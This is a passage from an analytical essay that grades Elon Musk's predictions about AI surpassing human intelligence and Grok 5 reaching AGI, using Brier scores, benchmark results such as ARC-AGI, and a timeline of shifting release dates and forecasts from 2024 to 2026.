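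The terms of this bet were much less favorable to Musk than those of the 2022 bet. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so Marcus and Hankejh would win if they found a single intellectual task that the best people could do and AI could not. Marcus listed some tasks at the top of human ability, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. He also listed things that ordinary people do, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases, learning a new video game within hours, and babysitting.

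Part of that list goes beyond what Musk had claimed. Riding a mountain bike through a forest or cleaning an unfamiliar flat requires a body, which a very intelligent machine could lack. If Musk had accepted, the two sides would have had to remove those items or argue about them later. Marcus did not need them. His reading of Musk's claim is strict, but Musk had invited it by defining superintelligence in 2023 as smarter than any human "at anything" and by using the phrase "smarter than the smartest human" with Tangen.

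Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believed. If the stakes were equal, the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance above 50%, and "probably" ought to mean at least that. At 60%, a $10 million stake has an expected gain of $2 million:

0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $10 million = $2 million.

That is very little money for one of the richest people in the world, and accepting would have given a critic months of publicity, so even a confident forecaster might well have ignored the offer. Because Musk did not respond, nobody ever settled with him what would count as his prediction being right.

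Somebody else did bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks, based on two of Marcus's earlier essays. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it cannot, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds Brundage needs a probability of success above

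20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%

for the bet to be worth making. This gives observers something that Musk's forecasts lack, a confident prediction with a number attached and a panel of judges to decide it. In September 2026 Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks that AI had managed at approximately zero. That was always a harsh count, and it has become harder to defend since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later, because one of Marcus's standing challenges is a discovery of Nobel quality.

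### What AI could do at the end of 2025

The best case for Musk is the breadth of AI systems' knowledge. Fortune (2025) reported that when he presented Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". He was promoting a product, and "almost all graduate students" is a lower standard than the smartest human, but he had a fair point with "simultaneously". By the end of 2025, several AI systems could answer advanced questions in chemistry, contract law and medieval history fairly well, in dozens of languages, which no human can do. If "smarter than any one human" means that no individual would beat the machine in an exam covering every subject, the forecast had arguably come true.

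AI was also strong in depth in a few fields, especially mathematics. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, counts this as a hit for those who had predicted a gold by 2025. The result is impressive but not superhuman. About a tenth of the contestants won gold that year, and five teenagers got full marks. Professional mathematicians work on problems that take months or years.

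In April 2024 Yigit Ihlamur, an AI researcher and investor, told PYMNTS for its article *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* that "Elon is right" and that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas". This describes the end of 2025 very well, but Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human at anything one might name. In the same article Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, thought it highly unlikely that AI would surpass human intelligence within ten years. His definition included consciousness or self-awareness, a condition Musk had not set.

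The most useful measurement from around the deadline comes from *A Definition of AGI*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and became an adviser to xAI when it started, so he had no obvious motive to embarrass Musk. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind many modern IQ tests, and divides 100 points equally among ten of them, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. An AI that matched the educated adult on all ten would score 100%.

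GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. It got all ten points for mathematics, all ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and four for vision. Like GPT-4, it got zero for storing new long-term memories. On its own, it did not remember what it had been told days earlier unless someone supplied the information again.

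The test caps each ability at ten points, which works against Musk because it cannot measure how far AI had moved ahead of people in its best subjects. A model that outdid every living mathematician would get the same mark for mathematics as one that matched a good graduate. The equal weights are also a choice, and someone who cared mostly about reasoning and knowledge would score GPT-5 much higher. Still, the test does show that AI was behind people in other subjects, which is what matters for a forecast about being smarter than *any* human. GPT-5 fell short of an ordinary educated adult in most of the ten abilities, and Musk had set the standard at the smartest person in the world.

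OpenAI and its rivals released better models between GPT-5 and the deadline, but none improved enough to fulfil Musk's prediction. Marcus and Hankejh would have won their bet easily, since they needed only one gap in AI's abilities and there were several, including the lack of the memory for new experiences that any office worker relies on. Musk's own "fundamental question" test also suggests that the prediction failed, since AI did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, his example, until almost eleven months after the end of 2025.

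The forecast for the end of 2025 failed as Musk defined it. AI Forecast Ledger and Boys Who Cried AI both reached that verdict, but their judgements are anonymous and add little to the evidence. The second deadline he gave Tangen, 14 weeks later on 8 April 2026, also passed without the forecast coming true. Musk never attached a number to "probably". If he meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, and if he meant 80%, it is 0.64. Both are worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by guessing 50%. The December post was the most overconfident of the three statements, because he had become more confident even with nine more months of evidence.

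## 2025 to January 2026: the date moves to the end of 2026

Early in 2025, Musk gave a later date than the end of 2025, which he had forecast in a post the previous December. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would be smarter than the smartest human "by maybe next year or a couple years", as quoted by Muskwiki, an unofficial collection of notes on his interviews. That means 2026 or 2027.

In June 2025, Musk again said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as he had in 2023, could arrive that year. It would come in 2025 or, "for sure," in 2026, according to Podex's *Digital Superintelligence, Multiplanetary Life, and How to Be Useful ft. Elon Musk*. A Chinese transcript of the talk contains the same prediction. *Join us at AI Startup School*, by the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists him as a speaker at its event in San Francisco on 16 and 17 June, to which it invited 2,000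 computer science students and recent graduates.

This was his firmest commitment so far. In 2023 he had said only "I would be surprised," and in 2024 he had told Tangen "probably". A superintelligence, as Musk defines it, has also passed the one-human threshold, so he had now named 31 December 2026 as the latest date for both.

He sounded less certain in September on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) reported that he said AI could be more intelligent than any individual human by 2026. "By 2026" might mean the start or the end of that year, though the end fits his other statements better. He seems to have stopped predicting 2025 by then.

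In December Musk spoke to xAI's staff at a meeting in San Francisco. The public account of the meeting comes from *Business Insider*, and other outlets repeated it. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*, he told them that the company could become the market leader if it survived the next two to three years, and that it might reach AGI as soon as 2026. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) gave the range as the next couple of years, with 2026 as the early end. This forecast was about xAI alone. Its tentative wording seems to fit his estimate in October that Grok 5 had only a 10% chance of reaching AGI.

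### Moonshots

"I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026," Musk said in an interview on *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript of the interview and dated it 6 January 2026. They must have recorded the interview in the second half of December 2025, because Diamandis mentioned a survey from mid-December and Musk still called 2026 "next year". Because the podcast came out in January, listeners could easily take "next year" to mean 2027.

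He did not define AGI, but other parts of the conversation suggest that he had a fairly low standard in mind. He thought AI could already do at least half of all jobs that involve only information, and that people kept those jobs mainly through inertia. He said AI could not yet do rocket engineering but probably would be able to in 2026. A moment later he weakened this to AI being "meaningfully helpful" in a year, though an AI smarter than any human at anything would do more than help. He also expected Tesla's humanoid robots to need three years to outdo the best surgeons (Fortune, 2026). So by AGI he may have meant AI that can do most computer work, which could arrive well before AI passes the one-human threshold.

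Musk based the date on expected gains in efficiency. He said that hardly anyone in AI understood how much more intelligence developers could get from a model of a given file size. He thought better algorithms alone could bring a hundredfold gain on the same computer. Computers were also improving, and budgets were growing, as his other host, Dave Blundin, pointed out. Musk concluded that AI would keep improving about tenfold a year.

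He had used the same rate in October 2024, and it fits badly with the change of date. In December 2024 he expected AI to pass any single human within about 12 months, which at tenfold a year means that it had to become 10 times better. A year later, after a supposed tenfold improvement, he expected to wait up to another 12 months. If AGI meant the same threshold, the total improvement needed since December 2024 was now

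10 × 10 = 100 times,

so he had underestimated the distance by a factor of up to ten. Either that or progress had been slower than tenfold. Musk discussed neither possibility, and Blundin objected only that Musk was too pessimistic about how soon AI would then exceed all humans combined.

### Davos

Musk gave the last forecast of this period on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock and the Forum's interim co-chair, asked whether he was more certain about the next three, five or ten years. Musk said he did not know what would happen in ten years. According to the Forum's transcript, he then said that AI "might" be smarter than any human "by the end of this year", and added, "I would say no later than next year." He expected AI to become smarter than all humans combined in 2030 or 2031.

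His only stated reason was "the rate at which AI is progressing". Earlier in the conversation, he had called electricity the limiting factor for deploying AI. He said chip makers would soon, "maybe even later this year", produce more chips than anyone outside China could switch on. He did not say whether a shortage of power could delay the date.

In January 2026, Musk's early date was the end of 2026, a year later than in 2024. His later date had also moved. In June 2025 he was sure that AI would reach that level by the end of 2026, but seven months later his limit was the end of 2027. The limit had gone from about 18 months away to 23.

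### What would count as a miss

If AI passed the one-human threshold in the middle of 2027, Musk's six statements would differ widely in accuracy, even though he made them within about a year and they all concerned roughly the same event.

| Statement | Wording | Result if AI passes the threshold in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Rogan, early 2025 | "by maybe next year or a couple years" | roughly right |
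| Y Combinator, June 2025 | this year or, "for sure," next | wrong |
| *All-In*, September 2025 | could happen by 2026 (reporter's paraphrase) | not wrong, since "could" rules nothing out |
| xAI staff meeting, December 2025 | xAI might reach AGI as soon as 2026 (reporters' paraphrase) | not wrong, for the same reason |
| *Moonshots*, December 2025 | "I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026" | wrong, if AGI meant this threshold |
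| Davos, January 2026 | "might" by the end of 2026, "no later than" 2027 | right |

"Might" is compatible with almost any probability. If Musk meant 5%, a miss at the end of 2026 would give him an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. "For sure" literally means 100%, and a miss would then score 1, the worst possible result. Reading it as 95% to allow for ordinary exaggeration would still give a score of 0.90.

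At Davos Musk used a very weak word for the early date and a strong phrase for the late one. "Probably", the word he used with Tangen in 2024, falls between the two and commits a forecaster to a claim without implying certainty. The Davos wording is a reasonable way to describe a range, but headlines tend to feature the early date, and the forecast can't be proved wrong until 31 December 2027.

The deadline in Musk's June statement is a year earlier than the one he gave at Davos. He never withdrew "for sure", so the June statement still counts as a separate forecast, and if it proves wrong, his looser wording at Davos does not change that.

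### What Grok was supposed to discover

On the night of 9 July 2025, Musk presented Grok 4, xAI's new model, and made predictions that are easier to check because he named things the model would produce. He expected Grok to "literally discover new technologies that are actually useful no later than next year", and perhaps by the end of 2025, according to Israel Hayom (2025). He said it might discover new physics in 2026 and would "almost certainly" do so within two years. These predictions set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for useful technology and July 2027 for new physics.

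These forecasts are about Grok alone. Musk also gave a baseline for them when he admitted that Grok "has not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics", according to the machine-made transcript on Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!*. Grok could already write computer programs by then, so ordinary software cannot count as a new technology in his sense, which rules out the easiest way to claim that the forecast came true.

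His confidence came partly from exam results. Musk called Grok 4 "better than PhD level in every subject", but limited the claim to academic questions and conceded that the model sometimes lacked common sense. Engadget reported that the standard version solved around 40% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and that a version running several copies together solved over half. Those are good scores, but they are weak evidence of an ability to invent, because exam questions already have known answers.

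xAI's recent pace was a better reason for optimism. Jimmy Ba, who worked on the models, told viewers that Grok 2 had been only a concept twelve months earlier, as reported by Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. A company that had gone from there to Grok 4 in a year could reasonably expect its next models to do much more.

Some reporters made Musk's forecasts sound firmer than they were. TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update* reported him as saying that Grok would "likely" discover new technologies by the end of 2025, but he had said that it "may". Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* kept his qualifiers, "may" for technology and "possibly" for physics.

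The early date almost certainly passed without a discovery. When Musk recorded *Moonshots* in the last weeks of 2025, he was spending much of his time on chip design and rockets. He said of chip design that it would be nice to "hand it off to the AI", and that this would be possible soon enough. Rocket engineering was still beyond AI. If Grok had invented something useful by then, he would have had good reason to tell the hosts.

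The best candidate from 2026 is a mathematical result. Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Cracks 30-Year-Old Graph Theory Conjecture, Musk Says* (2026) reports that on 23 July Musk announced that Grok 4.5 had resolved a 30-year-old conjecture in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Such a result would be a discovery, but it is neither a technology nor physics. About ten minutes later Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 was fast and cheap but not as capable as Fable. He almost certainly meant Claude Fable, the model made by xAI's competitor Anthropic, though Basenor took Fable for an internal xAI model.

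Grok's rivals did produce some modest new physics. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed a new formula about gluons, the particles that hold a proton together, and another OpenAI model proved it. Physicists had long assumed that, in the simplest approximation, certain gluon collisions could not happen. OpenAI and physicists from several universities showed that they can when the particles move in a particular arrangement, according to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released further physics results and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long some hard computing problems must take.

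Musk was therefore right that AI would begin to make discoveries at about this time, but he had promised that Grok would make them. The technology forecast has less than four weeks left, and Grok has no well-documented invention that would fulfil it. The physics forecast has seven months left, and Grok could still fulfil it if a formula like OpenAI's would count.

### Whether Musk acknowledged the change

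On *Moonshots*, Musk came closest to discussing his earlier dates. When he said AGI would come in 2026, Diamandis replied that he had heard Musk say so before. "I've said that for a while actually," Musk answered. This was true in that he had been naming 2026 as at least a possibility since early 2025. But twelve months before the recording he had been posting about the end of 2025, and Diamandis did not ask about that date.

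Elsewhere in the interview, Musk readily cited past predictions that he considered correct. He told the hosts to check his old tweets if they doubted that he had predicted the fall in the cost of reaching orbit, and he described a letter in which a Stanford professor said all his predictions about lithium-ion batteries had come true.

At Davos he did not mention the 2025 date either, and Fink moved on to questions about what had inspired him. Musk ended the session by saying that it is better for quality of life to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", and he had said much the same on *Moonshots*. He offered this as advice about how to live, not as an excuse for a missed date, but someone who believes it has little reason to correct a forecast for being too early.

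His silence is partly defensible, because the later of the two deadlines he gave Tangen did not pass until April 2026. In 2025 he could have thought he was only moving towards the late end of his own range. The December 2024 post is harder to excuse, because in it he gave only the end of 2025.

Several reporters noticed that Musk had left out his earlier prediction. Gizmodo's December 2025 headline included "He Predicted AGI by 2025 Last Year", and the article reprinted an exchange from May 2024 in which Logan Kilpatrick, who led a Google AI product, asked how long it would be until AGI. Musk replied "Next year", without qualification. Morocco World News (2025) pointed out that this deadline was only weeks away. Digital Watch's *xAI could reach AGI by 2026 as the AI race intensifies* mentioned Musk's "shifting timelines", but also suggested that AGI might be closer than people had expected,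 although Musk's own date had just moved later.

Coverage of Davos was less careful. PPC Land (2026) presented the forecast as an acceleration, which was fair relative to other predictions in the industry but misleading about Musk's own. Business Today's *AI smarter than any human is coming by next year* (2026) quoted him as saying "Definitely by next year", words that do not appear in the Forum's transcript. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* (2026) ran two of his sentences together, so that "no later than next year" seemed to be his date for AI surpassing all of humanity. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) presented AI as already smarter than any individual human, though Musk had only predicted this.

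In March, Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, gave the harshest account, writing that Musk's habit is to "make a bold prediction, miss it, then quietly push the goalpost forward". "Quietly" is fair, but Musk began to name 2026 long before 2025 was over, so he moved the date before he had missed it. Electrek also wrote that he had been wrong about AI every time, which cannot be right while his 2023 forecasts for 2028 and 2029 are still open. Sherwood News (2026) was more exact, noting in the same month that the two years Musk had allowed in April 2024 had a month left and that AGI had not yet arrived.

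## The odds that Grok 5 would reach AGI

Musk seldom gives numerical odds in his AI forecasts, but in the autumn of 2025 he did so for Grok 5, the model xAI was beginning to train. On 17 September he wrote on X that xAI now had "a chance of reaching AGI" with it, and added, "Never thought that before." TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025) inferred that AGI might arrive by the end of that year, when xAI expected to release the model.

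On 18 October, Musk put the probability that Grok 5 would reach AGI at "10% and rising", according to TeslaMagz's *Elon Musk says grok 5 has a 10% chance of achieving AGI* (2025), an article on a fan site. By AGI he meant AI that can do anything a human with a computer can do. This is an easier standard than "smarter than any human, at anything", his 2023 definition of superintelligence, because it excludes physical tasks such as cooking and surgery, and because the AI only has to match people. It is still demanding, because a human with a computer can keep a company's accounts for a year, or remember in November what a client asked for in March.

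Musk did not say whether "a human" means a typical office worker or whoever is best at the task. If he meant the typical worker, his standard resembles most definitions of AGI. If he meant the best person, it comes close to the one-human threshold for all work done on a computer.

By "and rising", Musk may only mean that his estimate used to be lower. But if he expected it to keep rising, he should already have given a higher number, because anyone sure they will believe 20% next month has good reason to believe 20% today. More generally, a consistent forecaster's probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so 10% fits an even chance of rising to 20% or falling to zero.

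TeslaMagz also quoted Musk as writing that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". This conflicts with the 10%. If Grok 5 is certain to be one or the other, and has a 10% chance of being AGI, then it has a

100% − 10% = 90%

chance of being something that nobody can tell apart from AGI but that is not AGI. That could make sense if AGI required a hidden quality such as consciousness. Musk's definition is only about what the AI can do, so an AI that matched AGI at every task would be AGI.

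The 10% figure is the better guide to what he thought, because he gave investors a similar estimate. On 14 November, at the annual conference of the investment firm Baron Capital, he said Grok 5's chance of reaching AGI was not zero but not high either. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) gives his estimate there as about 10%, so it had apparently not risen in four weeks. He was much bolder about how Grok 5 would compare with its rivals. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* quotes him as saying it would be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin".

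Musk does not seem to have published another percentage since. On 14 September 2026 someone on X asked him how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and he replied that this would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Taken literally, the reply means that Grok 5 will certainly be AGI, but he may only have meant that the question would be worth asking about Grok 5.

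### What the ARC-AGI scores showed

TeslaMagz traced Musk's new confidence to Grok 4's test results, especially on ARC-AGI. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the original version of this test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and paint it red.

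Chollet designed the puzzles so that ordinary people could solve them. Each puzzle has its own rule, so having memorised much of the internet is little help to a model. A high score is therefore better evidence of reasoning than a high score on a chemistry or law exam, where a model may have seen very similar questions.

Grok 4 scored 66.6% on the original test and 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. Most systems struggled to reach 5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to TeslaMagz. The previous best was 8.6%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 nearly doubled that record, a clear advance, but still failed about five puzzles out of six. Its score was also three-quarters lower than on the original test, which measures the same skill. People would also score somewhat lower on harder puzzles, but a drop that steep suggests that Grok 4 had only partly learned to find unfamiliar rules.

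Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI would have been weak evidence for Musk's claim. Its puzzles take minutes and test only reasoning about new problems, which is one of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They do not test the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked. Someone who is very good at them might still be unable to manage a project, notice that a customer is unhappy or learn an employer's software.

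One can also work out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the change in Musk's mind. Suppose that "never thought that before" meant he had previously put the chance at 1%. Evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio between how likely it is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. Going from 1% to 10% requires a ratio of

(10 ÷ 90) ÷ (1 ÷ 99) = 11.

Grok 4's score would therefore have to be 11 times as likely if the next Grok were going to be AGI as if it weren't. That is hard to believe, because leading companies' new models often set records on some test, and nearly all of those models were followed by another that was better but not AGI. A ratio of 2 seems generous, and it would have raised Musk's estimate from 1% to about 2%. He may have started above 1%, or seen unpublished early results from Grok 5.

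Another of Grok 4's results was closer to his definition. Vending-Bench tests whether a model can run a small simulated business, and Grok 4 finished with a net worth of $4,694, far ahead of its competitors, according to xAI's launch claims, which Devicebase reproduced. Keeping a business going through many small decisions is the kind of thing a human with a computer does, although the test simulates only one simple trade.

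### Size, live data and video

Musk's other reasons concerned Grok 5 itself, most prominently its size. He told the Baron conference that it would have six trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, compared with three trillion for the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. Larger models tend to perform better if they get enough data and training. But the three trillion figure is uncertain, since *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* puts Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion.

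xAI's next models show how poor a guide size can be. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, as Musk announced in a post quoted in IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). It is thus smaller than Grok 4 by either count, yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it at its release as the company's smartest model yet. Better training had more than made up for the smaller size. 新智元 gives another example, GLM-5.4 by the Chinese company Zhipu, which passes data through some of its layers repeatedly. It has 750 billion parameters and reportedly performs like models three or four times as large.

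It is not certain that Grok 5 will have six trillion parameters. In April 2026 Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once at Colossus II, its newer data centre, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, and by early December xAI had not announced the model's final size, according to 新智元.

Musk also cited live data from X. This data helps a model answer questions about today's news, and xAI has easier access to it than its rivals. But Grok has drawn on X since its first version in 2023, so the data can't explain why Musk began to take AGI seriously only in September 2025. AI also usually fails to do a person's job for reasons other than a lack of recent posts. An accountant, for example, gains little from knowing what people on X said this morning, and much of it is wrong.

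Grok 5's planned ability to follow video is a better argument that it could reach AGI. The model was to accept text, pictures, video and sound, including live video, and to make its own software tools when it needed them. People who work at computers watch screens, join video calls and use programs designed for human eyes, so an AI that cannot follow video will fail at some of what they do. If Grok 5 can follow it well, it will have overcome one clear obstacle to AGI as Musk defined it.

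The models xAI has released are some way from that. Grok 4.7 takes in text and images but produces only text, according to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026). (Musk announced SpaceXSI as xAI's latest name in October.) In September, Musk said that Grok 4.7's performance with material other than text needed fixing, IT之家 reported.

In August 2026, long after giving the odds, Musk offered another reason for them on a SpaceX earnings call. He told investors that Grok 5 would learn from all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, and that he hoped to make it the best AI engineer in the world. Rivals cannot buy this data, and engineering data is useful because tests usually show whether a design worked. It could well make Grok 5 unusually good at rocket engineering, but it would help much less with tasks such as bookkeeping. Neither this data nor video would by itself enable a model to keep learning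 on the job.

### The release dates

SpaceXSI had not released Grok 5 by 7 December 2026, as 新智元 confirmed that day. The company's release notes, last updated on 13 November, have no entry for it, and the newest main model they list is Grok 4.7. The expected release date has moved several times. In August 2026, CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, gave the latest target as the end of the year.

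| When the date was current | Expected release of Grok 5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | before the end of 2025 | TechRadar, TeslaMagz |
| November 2025 | first quarter of 2026 | 新智元 |
| August 2026 | before the end of 2026 | CometAPI |
| 10 November 2026 | perhaps two or three months away, so January or February 2027 | 新智元 |

The expected release of Grok 5 moved back by 12 to 13 months in the roughly 14 months between the first row and the last. In September 2025 it was expected in about three and a half months, and in November 2026 it was still expected to take another two or three months.

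Musk's dates for smaller releases also slipped, though by less. In early December 2025 he promised Grok 4.20 in three or four weeks (Çelebi, 2025, *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks*). Developers got it on 10 March 2026, about nine weeks after the end of that range. The release notes cover access for developers, so some users of the Grok app may have had it sooner. Grok 4.7 was due around 12 September (The Standard, *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*) and came out on 21 September.

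In June 2026 Musk said that the company would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. It nearly kept to this pace at first, releasing Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 in September. The monthly releases then stopped. In mid-November Musk described a limited release of Grok 4.8 to some users, to be followed by one or two weeks of finishing work. Schock (2026) noted in *Grok 4.8* that this period had passed, and on 7 December several versions were still in testing. A rumour that the model would come out on 9 December was based on a pale 9 in a teaser image.

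The company had good reasons to be late. In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from its foundations (Pearl, 2026, *Not 'Used to Losing'*). Its engineers, with help from people who had written software for Starlink and Starship, spent six to eight months rewriting the programs that train and run its models. Musk expects new models to benefit increasingly from the rewrite. In October 2025, five months before he admitted that the company needed rebuilding, he had given Grok 5 a 10% chance of reaching AGI. Either he didn't yet know how much was wrong, or he knew and still thought Grok 5 could reach AGI.

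The delay also makes the forecast easier to fulfil. Musk gave odds on a model called Grok 5, with no deadline, and xAI decides which model gets that name. If xAI had released its best model in March 2026 as Grok 5, that model would almost certainly have failed the test. A model released as Grok 5 in February 2027 will have had almost another year of work and may be much larger. This matters for scoring the forecast because Musk was talking in October 2025 about a model he expected within weeks or months.

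### Grok and its rivals

Grok came closest to leading the field in August 2026. SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.6 could outperform Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some areas, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). A week later, Grok 4.6 tied Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with each scoring 59, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The index measures how well models use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, which is much closer to Musk's definition of AGI than solving coloured-grid puzzles is.

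Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, judged Grok 4.6 slightly less favourably. It placed the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but a little behind Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to The Standard. Musk replied that Grok 4.7 would surpass its existing rivals. By 14 September, a week before Grok 4.7 was released, he was describing it as roughly equal to Opus 5.0 and not as good as Opus 5.1. He thought Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything then available.

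By Musk's own ranking, the Grok that customers could use in the autumn was two versions behind the best models on sale. He did not expect Grok 4.8 to close the gap, saying on 10 November that it was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5. A year earlier he had promised the smartest AI in the world by a wide margin, and he was now comparing Grok 5 with a model Anthropic had released in September.

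He had been just as frank inside the company. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a start-up whose software helps programmers write code with AI. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported that, on the day SpaceX announced this, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that the AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. The account comes from five anonymous insiders, according to Pearl, but it fits what Musk was writing in public. Musk has an incentive to praise Grok, so his admissions of its weakness deserve more trust than his promises.

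His own engineers had reached the same view months before. Some at SpaceX were slow to adopt Grok for technical work because other tools did it better, and some xAI staff wrote code with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). Programming is a large part of what people do with computers, so a model that its makers would rather not program with is a long way from doing everything people do with computers.

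Grok Bot is the product that comes closest to putting Musk's definition into practice. The company launched it in August 2026 as an assistant that works on its own computer and does several tasks at once. On 7 October Musk announced that it would also use Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney, the music generator Suno and others alongside the company's own models. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying it would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome".

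Combining models from several companies is a sensible way to run a product, and many AI services do it. Musk did not specify which jobs would go to Claude, but using it at all means he considered a rival's model the better choice for at least some of the work a human does with a computer.

A chip shortage is probably not the main reason Grok is behind. According to 新智元, SpaceX filings show that Colossus II, which is training Grok 5, also supplies Anthropic with computing power under agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If chips alone could have made Grok 5 into AGI, xAI would have had a strong reason to keep them for itself.

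A model several times the size of Grok 4.8, trained with better software on data that nobody else has, could still overtake the others. But when Musk gave his odds, he expected Grok 5 to start in the lead, and it now has to catch up.

### How to score a 10% forecast

If Grok 5 comes out and is not AGI, Musk's 10% earns a Brier score of

(0.10 − 0)² = 0.01,

which is excellent. If it is AGI, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, which is terrible, although Musk would no doubt present it as a triumph. A single miss refutes nothing, because he gave a miss a 90% chance. "Will be AGI or something indistinguishable" is far more exposed. Read as 100%, it would score 1.

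Grok 5 falling short of AGI would barely help to choose between Musk and his critics either. A sceptic might give it a 0.1% chance of reaching AGI, compared with Musk's 10%. If it falls short, the result favours the sceptic by only 1.11 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome 99.9% and Musk gave it 90%. If it reaches AGI, the result favours Musk by 100 to 1. Someone who gives a small chance to a dramatic event therefore loses little credibility if it doesn't happen and gains a lot if it does.

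It would take many forecasts to show that Musk's 10% estimates are too high. If he made ten unrelated predictions and 10% was the right probability for each, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten failed. That chance does not drop below 5% until there are 29 predictions. Musk has given a probability like this for Grok 5 and for hardly anything else, so nobody can tell how good he is at estimating them.

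### Whether 10% fits his forecasts for 2026

In the same months, Musk was predicting that AI would become smarter than any single human in 2026. That prediction covered models from every company, so it doesn't contradict his 10% estimate for Grok 5 alone.

An AI that is smarter than any human at anything can also do whatever a human with a computer can do. So if Grok 5 has a 10% chance of the easier achievement, it has at most a 10% chance of passing the one-human threshold. Other models have to supply the rest:

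chance for other models ≥ chance for any model − 10%.

At Davos, Musk said only that AI "might" get there by the end of 2026. If he meant a 10% chance, Grok 5's 10% would be enough without any other models. On *Moonshots*, he said "I think we'll hit AGI next year", which suggests at least 60% if he was using AGI in that sense, so other models would need at least a 50% chance. In June 2025, he said "for sure", which might mean 95%, and other models would then need 85%.

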